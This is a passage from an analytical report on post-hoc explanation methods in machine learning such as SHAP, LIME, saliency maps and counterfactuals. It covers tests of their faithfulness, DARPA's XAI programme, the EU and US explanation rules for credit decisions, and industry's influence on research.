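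"Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box" tests its method on a small network that predicts first-year law-school grades from college grades, an entrance exam and race. It uses this dataset because models trained on it are biased against Black students. For one Black student with a college average of 3.3 and an exam score of 28, the program looked for changes that would raise the predicted grade to the average. When it measured the size of the changes by simple squared distance, it suggested a college average of 5.3 (impossible on the usual four-point scale), an exam score of 28.9, and being white. When it used the paper's recommended distance on the same network, it left the college average unchanged and suggested an exam score of 33.5 and being white.

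This revealed that the network used race, but a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged would not show that a model is unbiased. The same network made the predictions for white students, yet the program never suggested changing their race.

A counterfactual also describes the model, not the world. For some patients in a diabetes dataset, the program gave a new insulin level that would change the risk score if everything else stayed fixed, but a real patient's insulin might not change without other measurements changing too. In photographs, the smallest change that flips a network's answer is often too faint for people to see. Such a change is a true counterfactual but explains nothing to a human reader. Researchers already knew these changes as adversarial perturbations and used them to fool networks.

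### Why these methods spread

Post-hoc methods do not change a model's accuracy, which matters because many practitioners, as *The Price of Interpretability* (2019) observes, hesitate to give up any accuracy. This also suited researchers who competed on benchmarks, because they could aim for the highest score and explain the model later.

The methods also have few requirements. TREPAN, LIME and Kernel SHAP only need to be able to run the model, and saliency maps need gradients, which any software for training neural networks can calculate. People can use these methods on a model they didn't build and don't understand. In 2016, LIME took under three seconds on a laptop to explain one prediction by a random forest of 1,000 trees, but about ten minutes for a large image network.

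Lundberg and Lee released SHAP's code for free with their paper, and programmers were still updating it in 2026, according to its *Release notes*. ClickHouse's *shap* page lists about 300 million downloads, but many of these are probably automatic installations. Interviews give a better idea of what people use. For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), researchers interviewed 15 experts in industry and universities, of whom eight had used SHAP, seven LIME and six a gradient method. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) reports that 39 of 56 scientific papers using explainable AI relied on SHAP, but this figure is probably too high because "SHAP" was one of the search terms used to find them.

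Building a good interpretable model takes more work than applying a post-hoc method. Someone has to choose a form that readers can follow, and searching for a model that is both short and accurate can be slow. A subject expert then has to check the result, as with the asthma term. Much of this work has to be repeated for each new task, whereas the same few lines of SHAP code work on a loan model and a pneumonia model.

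The contrast is weaker for the simplest interpretable models, since logistic regression and greedy decision trees are also free and train in seconds. Post-hoc explanations also require ongoing computation. LIME must query the model thousands of times for every new case, while a rule list needs no further computation to show how it reached a prediction.

Explanation methods were also convenient to publish. Lotfi and colleagues used a language model to survey papers on explainability at three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. They found that 77% proposed a new method, while only 11% formally defined what an explanation should achieve. LIME alone has inspired many variants. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) reports that many of the papers proposing these variants start from a known flaw in LIME and compare their version only with the original, so practitioners have little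 basis for choosing among the variants.

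## What tests of post-hoc explanations have found

The popularity of LIME and SHAP shows that people find them convenient, but it is not evidence that their explanations are faithful. Rudin argues that no explanation of a black box can be completely faithful, and that people should therefore not rely on such explanations for high-stakes decisions. The argument has four steps:

1. An explanation that matched everything the model computes would equal the model, and nobody would need the original.
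2. Any other explanation must be wrong for some inputs.
3. An explanation that is right for 90% of cases is wrong for the other 10%, and users cannot tell which cases those are.
4. So users cannot trust the explanation, and they cannot trust the black box either.

The second step holds for surrogate models, which give an answer for every case and sometimes differ from the black box. It doesn't hold for narrower claims, such as a counterfactual about one applicant, because an explanation can be incomplete without being false. For example, a figure for a town's average income can be accurate even though it leaves out nearly everything about who earns what.

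Users can also find some of the errors. A hospital that has both TREPAN's tree and the network it imitates can run them on the same patient and see whether they agree, but not whether they agree for the same reasons. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica wrongly assumed that COMPAS used the same factors as a model that imitated it. ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the model depended on race as well as age and criminal history, and claimed that COMPAS depended on race too. But COMPAS does not seem to be linear, so the linear model's dependence on race may have reflected nonlinear effects of age and criminal history.

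The last step works only if the explanation was the user's main reason to trust the model. If it wasn't, a hospital that discards an unreliable explanation still has its other evidence, such as the model's accuracy on new patients. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), which otherwise sides with Rudin, points out that doctors have safely used acetaminophen (paracetamol) for decades because trials showed that it works, although nobody fully understands how. Rudin's stronger argument is that a bad explanation can give people confidence they would not otherwise have had. They also have two models to troubleshoot instead of one when something goes wrong.

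Rudin suggests calling these outputs "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, use a similar idea to defend some of the methods. A post-hoc explanation summarises a model much as an average summarises a dataset, and either is useful if people know which question it answers. Counterfactuals meet this condition because they show what would have to change to get a different prediction. Most feature attributions don't meet it. They are supposed to show which features are important, but different methods give very different answers, so they can't all be measuring the same thing.

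### Scrambling the network

If a saliency map shows what a network has learned, destroying what the network has learned should change the map. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), using networks trained to recognise ImageNet photographs, handwritten digits and clothing. They replaced the weights with random numbers, starting at the last layer and working back to the first, and made a new map of the same picture at each stage. In another test, they shuffled the labels on the training pictures and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. This network did no better than chance on new pictures, so its maps should have looked different from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

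Plain gradient maps changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant that sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network, makes cleaner-looking maps. But these maps barely changed, no matter how many layers the researchers scrambled. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the shapes in a picture without using a trained model.

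Some methods multiply the gradient by the pixel values, and their maps were harder to interpret. Scrambling the top layers disrupted the pattern of positive and negative values, but the outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers scrambled several more layers. The multiplication helps to explain this. In a picture of a digit, the background pixels are zero, so the map is zero there whatever the network does, and the digit stands out. Someone judging by eye could easily mistake a scrambled network's map for a sensible one.

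Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replied that the choice of pictures may have caused some of these failures. If a picture contains only a digit, a correct map should highlight the digit, and a random network's map may happen to do the same. They designed tasks where the two maps should differ. In one, each picture paired an object from one group, such as an espresso, with an object from another, such as a baboon, and the network had to name the object from the first group. The trained network's maps highlighted only the espresso, while an untrained network's maps highlighted both halves. Guided backpropagation did as well as the plain gradient.

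This is good evidence that guided backpropagation can reflect what a network has learned. With ordinary photographs, however, the method could still produce much the same map from a working network and a broken one. Yona and Greenfeld don't claim otherwise, and they conclude that the test may be too easy to pass to show which methods are better. Passing shows only that a map depends on the network's weights, and the map could still misrepresent what the network does with the picture.

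### When methods disagree

Most users don't run tests like these, but many compare several methods. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One had seen two explanations of the same loan refusal disagree on whether bankruptcy counted for or against refusing the loan.

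Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient-based methods to measure how much their explanations disagree. The simplest score they used is the fraction of top features that two methods share. If two methods each name five features and have three in common, the score is 0.6. A stricter score counts a feature only if it also has the same rank and sign in both lists.

On a small network trained to predict COMPAS risk categories from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of explanation methods sometimes ranked the features in partly opposite orders. Disagreement was generally worse on a credit dataset with 20 features, and worse again on news articles, where most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words. For photographs, agreement depended on the size of the image pieces being scored. LIME and Kernel SHAP, which scored whole patches, had a rank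 correlation of 0.90 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none), while two gradient methods that scored single pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

Some of this disagreement is harmless, because the methods answer different questions. Suppose a model adds 2 points to an applicant's score for every extra £1,000 of income, and the applicant earns exactly the average. The gradient for income is 2 points per £1,000, which correctly shows that a raise would help. SHAP gives income a share of 0, which is also correct, because an average income doesn't move the score away from the average. The study's results fit this explanation. Methods that measure the gradient agreed with one another, as did methods that multiply the gradient by the input, but the two groups disagreed.

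Krishna and colleagues showed researchers and data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked how they would choose between them. In 86% of responses, participants either used a rule of thumb, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that different explanation methods agree about it, and treating explanations as one of several checks. Such training would reduce confusion for users, but two methods can agree and both be wrong.

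Even a single perfect method would leave another kind of disagreement. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features carry overlapping information. Suppose two features, such as total debt and credit card debt, are nearly interchangeable. Training the model twice may produce two equally accurate versions, one relying mostly on total debt and the other on card debt. A faithful ranking has to put a different feature first for each version, so it can't be stable across training runs. The only way to avoid this conflict is to leave the two features unranked, which makes the ranking incomplete.

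This is Breiman's Rashomon effect again, and it also affects interpretable models such as the lasso. A lasso's weights correctly describe what that lasso does, but anyone who treats them as a finding about borrowers has the same problem as a SHAP user.

### What attributions cannot reveal

A refused applicant may want to know whether a higher income would help. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that SHAP may be no better than a coin toss at answering such questions. The same is true of integrated gradients, a popular method that adds up gradients between a blank input and the real one.

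The problem is easiest to see in a model that predicts an applicant's chance of approval from income alone. SHAP's shares must add up to the difference between the model's output for that applicant and its average output, so income gets the whole difference. If the average chance is 50% and this applicant's is 60%, income's share is +10 points, regardless of whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower the chance. The gradient would give the correct direction for a small enough change.

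The theorem covers every method with two properties. The method must be complete, which here means that the shares add up as just described. It must also be linear, which means that if a model simply adds up separate curves, each feature's share depends only on its own curve. Suppose a user looks at a feature's share and decides whether the output rises or falls as that feature increases. Let $p$ be the chance of being right about the rising model that is hardest to recognise, and $q$ the same for the hardest falling model. Then

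$$p + q \le 1$$

A coin toss gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so the shares are not guaranteed to do better than a coin toss. The proof shows that a model can combine any behaviour near the applicant with any share, because its behaviour in distant cases can make up the difference. This requires a flexible kind of model, such as a neural network. For a linear model, the shares give the right answer.

Real networks may not be the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. They tested whether explanation methods could identify which direction of change in a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in nearly every experiment. Simple gradients and LIME did much better on some of the five tabular datasets, but not all. Every method was close to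 guessing on the three image datasets, but this matters less because the tests treated each pixel as a feature, and few people want to know what brightening one pixel would do.

People use SHAP to answer these questions, though it was arguably meant only to divide up the gap between a prediction and the average prediction. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival, but values near zero don't show this.

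One recommendation is to decide on the question first and then run the model many times to answer it. For example, if there is a limit on how abruptly the output can change, about 20,000 runs are enough to check whether small changes to ten features affect it, with no false alarms and more than a 90% chance of catching a real effect.

The same assumption matters for other methods. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, ask how much an explanation narrows down what a model might be doing. Suppose a loan applicant starts with a list of every model the bank might be using. The decision rules out the models that would have decided this case differently, and the explanation then rules out those that would have come with a different explanation. The explanation is informative if the remaining models allow fewer patterns of predictions for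 other people than the decision alone did. If the list includes every smooth function, gradients and counterfactuals are uninformative. A counterfactual might tell the applicant that accounts averaging 80 months would have meant approval, but the model could still refuse at 81 months. SHAP is also uninformative if the list includes decision trees of any depth. All these methods become informative when the model is simple enough, for example a shallow tree or a function whose output cannot jump suddenly.

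These results, which cover tabular data, support a version of Rudin's argument. An explanation of one case is a poor guide to any other case unless the user knows something more about the model, such as that it responds smoothly to its inputs. A network with a million weights may do so even though nobody can follow its calculations. A bank that could guarantee this smoothness would make its counterfactuals more useful without switching to an interpretable model.

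### Experiments with people

A faithful explanation may still not help anyone. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports a series of experiments in which 3,800 people saw a model's predictions and could follow or overrule them. The models behaved identically, but they used different numbers of features, and some participants could see how the model worked while others saw a black box.

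People who saw a transparent model with few features were better at predicting its output than people who saw a black box. They were no better at following the model when that would have helped them, and they were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

This result counts against interpretable models as much as against post-hoc explanations, since the participants saw the real model and not an approximation. However, the study tested only whether a readable model helps people judge individual predictions. The doctors and researchers who found the asthma problem were inspecting a whole model before anyone used it, with medical knowledge and plenty of time. A readable model could help with that kind of inspection and still distract a busy user.

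Afroogh and colleagues collect more discouraging results. In a study of 457 clinicians diagnosing acute respiratory failure, a biased AI system with explanations lowered their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points. The explanations did not help them notice the bias, though the biased predictions alone could have caused the drop. In other studies, people trusted empty placebo explanations about as much as real ones, and when the AI was wrong, they performed best in the conditions they liked and trusted least.

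Explanations did help in the LIME experiment with messages about atheism and Christianity, probably because anyone could see that a word from a message header was irrelevant. Explanations may help most when the error is easy to recognise, and the clinicians' task was much harder.

### What researchers publish and what users report

Experiments with people are rare in machine-learning research. In *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) had a language model answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 papers from three leading conferences, mostly from 2023 and 2024. Only 11% of the papers reported user studies, while 56% reported some test of faithfulness. As mentioned earlier, the same survey found new methods in 77% of papers but formal definitions in only 11%. The researchers checked 25 of the language model's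 answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them. With so few answers checked, the true error rate could easily be twice the 12% they found.

In the survey's appendix, only about 25% of the papers claimed to be mainly about post-hoc explanations of black boxes, while about 50% claimed to study models that are interpretable by construction, which complicates the idea that post-hoc explanation took over. Most of these models were neural networks rather than rule lists or additive models, since only 16% of all the papers studied anything other than neural networks. The survey recorded what papers claimed, and such claims are often wrong. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024) observe in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* that many supposedly interpretable networks constrain only one part and leave the rest as opaque as before.

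Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 people who had used post-hoc methods, most of them academics:

| Response | Share of the 34 |
|---|---|
| The method helped significantly or moderately | 76% |
| Chose the method because it was easy to implement or well documented | 53% |
| Chose it because it was popular | 47% |
| Did not know how to check the quality of an explanation | 44% |
| Used a quantitative measure of correctness | 35% |
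| Chose it because rigorous research supported it | 29% |
| Did not check whether the explanations were correct | 24% |

Many people in the survey found the methods helpful even though many could not check them. They may have used explanations to get ideas and then tested the ideas in some other way. Madsen and colleagues describe this in drug discovery, where an explanation may point to a stretch of a genome that seems to matter and researchers then test whether it does in the laboratory. A bad explanation wastes some time, but nobody has to take it on trust. Or the users may have been mistaken, as people who trusted placebo explanations were. The survey does not show which is true, and people who liked the methods may have been more willing to answer it.

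The survey also included nine people who used only interpretable models. All nine said the models had helped, and seven said they had helped significantly, but three said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. The group is too small for a comparison.

### Reform or replacement

In a position paper, Moshkovitz and colleagues want researchers to say what an explanation is for, make claims that an experiment could refute, and test explanations on the people who will use them. They don't want researchers to stop working on new methods. Moshkovitz's co-authors include Rudin and researchers from both the disagreement study and the experiments with 3,800 people, so the paper is not an independent assessment of that work.

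Moshkovitz and colleagues consider the objection that deep learning also advanced by trial and error, long before anyone had a good theory of it. They answer that deep learning had benchmarks, so everyone could see when a new method was better. Explanation research has no comparable benchmark, and they list finding an equivalent of ImageNet among the field's open problems. A single score would bring back the narrowness that critics of benchmarks complain about, and Moshkovitz and colleagues prefer separate tests for separate tasks. But without any agreed test, researchers can produce hundreds of new methods without knowing whether they are improvements.

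Afroogh and colleagues, nearly 50 researchers from universities and companies, think reform will not be enough. They object to using post-hoc explanations to win users' trust, though they accept that the same tools can help developers find bugs. They turn Rudin's argument into a paradox. If a simple model explains a black box completely, the black box is unnecessary. If the explanation is only partial, people need a third model to explain how the first two are related, then a fourth, and so on forever.

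The second half of this is unconvincing. A partial explanation does not need another model to explain it, just as a city map does not need a second map showing what it omits. Users need to know how accurate the explanation is and where it applies, and they can often measure both.

The evidence from users supports Afroogh and colleagues more strongly. Instead of explanations, they want experts to test an AI system's outputs and certify it for particular uses, much as regulators approve a drug. Patients and loan applicants would then not have to judge a neural network themselves. But such testing can miss serious problems. In the pneumonia project, tests on held-out patients could not reveal the asthma problem, and a doctor trying out cases by hand would have found it only by thinking of asthma. Afroogh and colleagues would still study models' internals for technical purposes such as debugging,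 as long as nobody presents the results as explanations of disease or anything else outside the model.

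## How funding, law and business interests shaped explanation research

Afroogh and colleagues trace the rise of post-hoc explanation partly to two events of 2016. DARPA announced a research programme called Explainable Artificial Intelligence, or XAI, and the EU adopted a data protection law that, in their account, "enshrined" a right to have algorithmic decisions explained. They say the programme funded methods such as LIME and Grad-CAM, which marks the regions of an image that matter most to a network's answer. They argue that this made post-hoc explanation mainstream and interpretable models something of an afterthought, and that the law then made explanation a compliance matter for companies. The documents support weaker versions of their claims about the programme and the law.

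### What DARPA paid for

DARPA spent about a year planning the programme and published its call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, in August 2016. The call describes opacity as a side effect of better performance. Early AI systems could list the steps of their reasoning, but they were expensive to build and too brittle for real problems. The learned models that replaced them worked better but were harder to explain. DARPA was concerned about people who would have to act on the output of models they hadn't built. An intelligence analyst, for example, needs to know why a program has flagged some activity before deciding whether to investigate.

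Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019), write that the agency chose the word "explainable" over "interpretable" because it aimed to help users through good explanations, which also meant studying the psychology of explanation. David Gunning created and managed the programme but did not coin the term, because the programme's call for proposals cites a 2004 paper on an "explainable artificial intelligence system" for an Army training game.

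The call suggested three strategies and said that each was important to pursue:

- Deep explanation meant changing neural networks so that they learned features people could recognise, or training a second network to put the first one's decisions into words.
- Interpretable models meant developing alternatives that were easier to understand from the start. The first example was Bayesian Rule Lists, a method that Rudin had helped to invent.
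- Model induction meant experimenting on a black box and fitting a simpler model to the results. The example was LIME.

DARPA explicitly asked for interpretable models, but it assumed they would be less accurate and illustrated this with a chart that was not based on data. It was also relaxed about faithfulness in its discussion of model induction, where it suggested using "story generation" to "rationalize" plausible explanations of a system's reasoning. This is close to what Jacovi and Goldberg later warned against.

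In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a briefing for applicants, Gunning (2016) said he expected 8 to 12 teams, each costing between $800,000 and $2 million a year. Charles River Analytics, which led one team, put its four-year contract at close to $8 million, or about $2 million a year, the top of that range. The programme cost DARPA $11.1 million in the 2017 fiscal year. DARPA's budget papers (2019) list $17.4 million for 2018 and $18.8 million for 2019, which brings the three-year total to about $47 million, and request $26.1 million for 2020. The agency may have received less than it requested for 2020, as it did for 2019, when it requested $22 million.

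Work began in May 2017. Eleven teams built systems, a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory ran the evaluation. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2017), a progress report from that November, listed six of the 11 teams under deep explanation. The clearest example of a team working on interpretable models was at the University of Texas at Dallas. It worked on probabilistic models that were not deep networks, a family that includes decision trees. A team at Texas A&M planned to use a simpler model to explain a deep network's predictions, as TREPAN had done 20 years earlier. A Rutgers team explained decisions with examples. To justify calling a face angry, its system might show similar and dissimilar faces from the training data.

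DARPA's choice of test problems probably favoured deep networks more than its list of strategies did. Teams had to work on finding events of interest in multimedia data, controlling a simulated autonomous system, or both. Gunning told applicants that the first kind should include some structured data as well as images and video, and Texas A&M's plan listed several sources of tabular data. But most teams chose tasks such as answering questions about pictures, recognising activities in video, or playing the strategy game StarCraft II. A short rule list or an additive model has little to offer for such tasks, because its inputs would be pixels. DARPA had good reasons to choose these problems, since analysts watch video and the armed forces fly drones. Still, a programme that tested its methods on loan applications or patient records would have given interpretable models a better chance.

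### What the user studies found

DARPA wanted to know whether explanations helped people, something machine-learning researchers seldom tested. Gunning and Aha describe a design in which participants did a task under one of four conditions: with an explainable system, with the same system but no explanations, with only part of the explanations, or with a standard system that could not produce explanations. Researchers measured how satisfied people were, how well they could predict what the system would do, how well they did the task, and whether they trusted the system at the right times.

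About 12,700 people took part in the programme's studies, 10,800 of them without supervision, for example through Amazon Mechanical Turk. *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a 2021 presentation by Turek, the programme's second manager, lists the main lessons. People preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved performance only if the task was hard enough for people to need help, and the effort of reading them could make performance worse. Explanations were more useful when the AI was wrong.

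The last finding is the most encouraging and the hardest to reconcile with the discouraging studies that Afroogh and colleagues collected. The results may differ because the tasks did. Turek gives no effect sizes for the general lessons, so it is hard to tell how large the benefit was or how many of the studies found one.

One of Turek's examples shows that whether an explanation succeeds can depend on what the study measures. The Rutgers team and GE Healthcare built a system that looked for collapsed lungs in medical images and explained its answers by showing radiologists similar cases. The radiologists became better at predicting the system's answer than at telling whether the lung had collapsed. That is a success if the goal is to understand the model, as DARPA had listed, but a patient would care more about the diagnosis.

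The programme also produced evidence against its starting assumption that making a model easier to explain reduces its accuracy. A team led by the University of California, Berkeley, used an explanation method to find the parts of a picture that led to a network's answer, then checked whether they resembled the evidence the network had relied on in training. This raised accuracy from 82.3% to 85.0% on a set of bird photographs, from 86.9% to 88.3% on dogs, and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft. The gains were modest, and the model was still a deep network.

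DARPA had planned to finish by testing all the teams on common problems, somewhat as it had tested speech recognisers in the 1980s. The managers dropped this plan because they expected to learn more from a wide range of problems. Instead, the Naval Research Laboratory scored how well each team had designed its user study. The managers also gave up on a computer model to predict which explanations would work, because it proved too ambitious. By 2021 they had concluded that different users need different explanations and that the field still lacked simple, well-established ways to measure whether an explanation works. After four years, explanation research had a software toolkit and better-designed experiments, but no common benchmark.

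### Did DARPA make post-hoc explanation popular?

Research on explaining black boxes began before DARPA's programme. Simonyan and colleagues published their saliency maps in 2013. LIME appeared in February 2016, six months before DARPA's call, which cites it as existing work. The LIME paper thanks DARPA, but as a sponsor of TerraSwarm, an older research centre that studied networks of sensors. SHAP came out in May 2017, the month the programme started, and its acknowledgements name the National Science Foundation, the National Institutes of Health and the American Cancer Society.

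Grad-CAM is a better example for Afroogh and colleagues' argument. It first appeared in October 2016, before any of the XAI programme's teams had started work, so the programme did not fund its invention. But two of its inventors, Devi Parikh and Dhruv Batra, joined the team led by the defence contractor Raytheon BBN. Gunning lists Grad-CAM in that team's plan, and the acknowledgements in a later version of the Grad-CAM paper include the programme.

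DARPA's publicity may have mattered more than its money. Gunning's 2017 report displays 14 news headlines from April to November of that year, several of them about DARPA. By 2019, according to Gunning and Aha, the main AI and machine-learning conferences had held workshops on explanation. Researchers who had been working on separate problems now had a common name for their work and could tell reviewers and funders that the US military considered it important. But DARPA probably accelerated a trend that had already begun. Molnar and colleagues date the boom to about 2015, and deep networks were spreading quickly enough to create demand for explanations anyway. DARPA did not abandon interpretable models, but its budget could do little to offset everything else that favoured deep networks.

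### The dispute over a European right to explanation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) became law in 2016 and has applied since May 2018. Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects, such as the refusal of credit. Where the law allows such decisions, people can usually request human intervention, give their own view and contest the result. Other articles entitle them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The phrase "an explanation of the decision" appears only in Recital 71, part of the preamble, which helps courts interpret the law but is not itself binding.

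Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman argued in a 2016 paper that the regulation would effectively create a right to explanation. They thought this right would be hard to satisfy with complicated models and saw it as an opportunity for computer scientists to design better ones. Researchers cited the paper widely, often as though it had settled the legal question.

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied in a paper arguing that the right does not exist. They distinguished explaining how a system works in general, which a company can do in advance, from explaining why it reached a particular decision, which a company can do only afterwards. They found a binding duty to provide only the general kind. The drafting history supported them, because the European Parliament had proposed including a right to an explanation in the binding safeguards, but the final text left it in the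 preamble. Other lawyers, including Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles, answered that general information is hardly "meaningful" if it doesn't help people contest the decision they received.

Wachter and Mittelstadt, with Chris Russell, proposed the counterfactual method described earlier. It was meant to give people useful explanations whether or not the law required them, without forcing companies to reveal how their models worked.

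An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, and the customer wanted to know how the credit company had reached it. The case went to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, which ruled in February 2025 that people in this position have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to their data to reach the result. Goodman and Flaxman were therefore closer to the truth on the substance than their critics, although their confidence in 2016 had been premature.

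The court also said that it might be enough to tell a customer to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. This is effectively a counterfactual explanation, which a lender could give while keeping its neural network. The court said a complicated formula or a description of every step of the calculation would not be enough, because most people could not understand it.

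So the ruling does not require an interpretable model, and having one would not automatically satisfy it. A bank that sent customers a scorecard with 200 entries might fail the test even if every number were correct, but with the short loan rules at the start of this report it could explain a refusal in a sentence. Unfaithful explanations are a problem under the ruling because the company must describe what it "actually applied". A surrogate that reproduces the model's decision for different reasons would not do that, although a customer would have trouble proving it.

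Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret. The court held that secrecy can limit what the customer sees but does not automatically override the customer's right to the information. A company that claims secrecy must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the two interests and decides how much to disclose.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a more explicit right to an explanation. It applies to decisions based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including many used in hiring, education and credit scoring. The decision must seriously affect the person, who must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 also covers decisions that humans make with the help of AI. The organisation using the system must clearly and meaningfully explain the AI's role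 and the main elements of the decision. An employer might comply by telling an applicant that a program ranked them 40th of 200 because of limited experience and that a manager interviewed only the top 20. The article does not require the program's calculations to be understandable.

Under the Act's original timetable, Article 86 applied from August 2, 2026. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for these kinds of high-risk systems to December 2, 2027. Because Article 86 depends on the same high-risk category, it will probably have little practical effect before then. For now, the GDPR and the 2025 ruling matter more.

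The law can explain only part of the interest in post-hoc methods. LIME appeared two months before the EU adopted the GDPR, and nearly nine years passed before the court said what the regulation required. In the meantime, companies that feared large fines had a reason to buy or build explanation tools, and researchers had a reason to offer them. Uncertainty about the law may even have increased interest in these methods, since a method could seem useful for compliance without meeting any definite standard.

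### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, as Congress amended it in 1976, requires American lenders that refuse an application to give the applicant specific reasons or explain how to request them. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires these to be the principal reasons for the decision and to describe factors the lender actually considered. The lender need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can cite "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short.

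The official commentary on the regulation describes ways to find the reasons for a refusal when a lender uses a scoring system. One is to compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for all applicants, and to report the factors with the largest shortfalls. Suppose the average applicant gets 40 points for the age of their accounts and 50 for their level of debt, and a refused applicant gets 15 and 45. The shortfalls are 25 and 5, so account age is the main reason.

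This is a feature attribution, and regulators accepted it long before the term existed. For an additive model, SHAP gives the same numbers if it treats the features as independent, with shortfalls shown as negative. The lender's original method works because a scorecard has separate points for each factor. A neural network has no such points, so a lender that switches to one needs something like SHAP to produce the list. The American rule therefore created demand for attribution methods, even though it dates from when most scoring systems were simple enough not to need them.

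In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which enforces the rule for many lenders, told them that using a complicated algorithm did not excuse them from giving specific and accurate reasons. It added in a footnote that lenders using post-hoc explanations had to be able to check that the explanations were accurate, which might be impossible with less interpretable models. This was the closest a regulator in either place came to Rudin's position. But it was only guidance, and the bureau withdrew much of its guidance in 2025. The Act and Regulation B still require lenders to give reasons.

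Each system partly covers what the other leaves out. An American applicant gets the principal reasons for a decision even if a loan officer made it, but may not learn what would have changed it. Bilodeau and colleagues showed that attributions can be a poor guide to that. Under the GDPR, a European applicant may learn more about how the decision was made, but only if it was essentially automated. The Court of Justice widened that category in 2023 by ruling that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

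### Why companies might prefer a black box

Rudin thinks companies have a financial reason to avoid interpretable models, because customers won't keep paying for a model they can easily reproduce. If a short list of rules predicts rearrest about as well as a commercial product, a court can copy the rules and stop paying. Companies also may not bear the full consequences of their models' errors. When a wrong score keeps someone in prison, the prisoner suffers far more than the vendor does.

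A legal challenge over COMPAS did not force the company behind it to disclose its method. Eric Loomis, whom a Wisconsin court had sentenced to six years in prison, argued that the use of his COMPAS score was unfair because he could not see how the company had calculated it. In 2016 the state's supreme court allowed judges to consider the scores, as long as a score did not decide the sentence. It required that judges receive a written warning about the tool's limits, including that the company kept its method secret.

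Rudin proposes forbidding black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. Her milder proposal would require anyone selling a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. This would be easy to try and would make the seller responsible for the comparison. Neither the GDPR nor Regulation B includes a similar requirement.

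The argument explains why companies keep models secret better than it explains why they make them complex. If COMPAS would be fairly easy to understand once published, as Rudin believes, then its owner protected a readable model by keeping it secret. Lenders have long used simple scorecards without revealing how they assign points. Companies also sell data, software, regular updates and technical support, which a customer cannot copy from a page of rules. A vendor can therefore make money from an interpretable model, although it may need to charge for the service instead of the formula.

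Post-hoc explanations suit a company that wants to answer complaints while keeping its model secret. A counterfactual explanation gives an applicant one useful fact and reveals almost nothing else about the model. This secrecy is weaker against someone who can collect many explanations. In the extreme case of a linear model, one gradient reveals every weight.

### Who does the research

Business interests could also shape the field through the people and computers that companies pay for. In a 2023 article in *Science*, Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson measured how far AI research had moved from universities to companies:

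| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| New AI PhDs taking jobs in industry | 21% (2004) | about 70% (2020) |
| Papers at leading conferences with an industry co-author | 22% (2000) | 38% (2020) |
| Largest AI models that came from industry | 11% (2010) | 96% (2021) |
| Leading benchmark results involving industry | 62% (2017) | 91% (2020) |

By one estimate, US government agencies other than the Defense Department budgeted $1.5 billion for AI in 2021, while companies around the world spent more than $340 billion. The figures are not quite comparable, because corporate spending includes much besides research, but the gap is too large for that to matter much. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that companies produced nearly 90% of the notable AI models of 2024, up from 60% in 2023. Universities were still the leading source of highly cited papers.

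These shares show that companies have the most influence where research needs the most computing power, which is in work on large neural networks, for which no readable alternative was available. A graduate student can still develop a better decision tree on a laptop, but is likely to find more jobs, colleagues and citations by working on the models that companies are building. Companies can have this influence without opposing interpretable models. Their influence also does not establish how much of the shift came from commercial motives and how much from the fact that deep networks worked.

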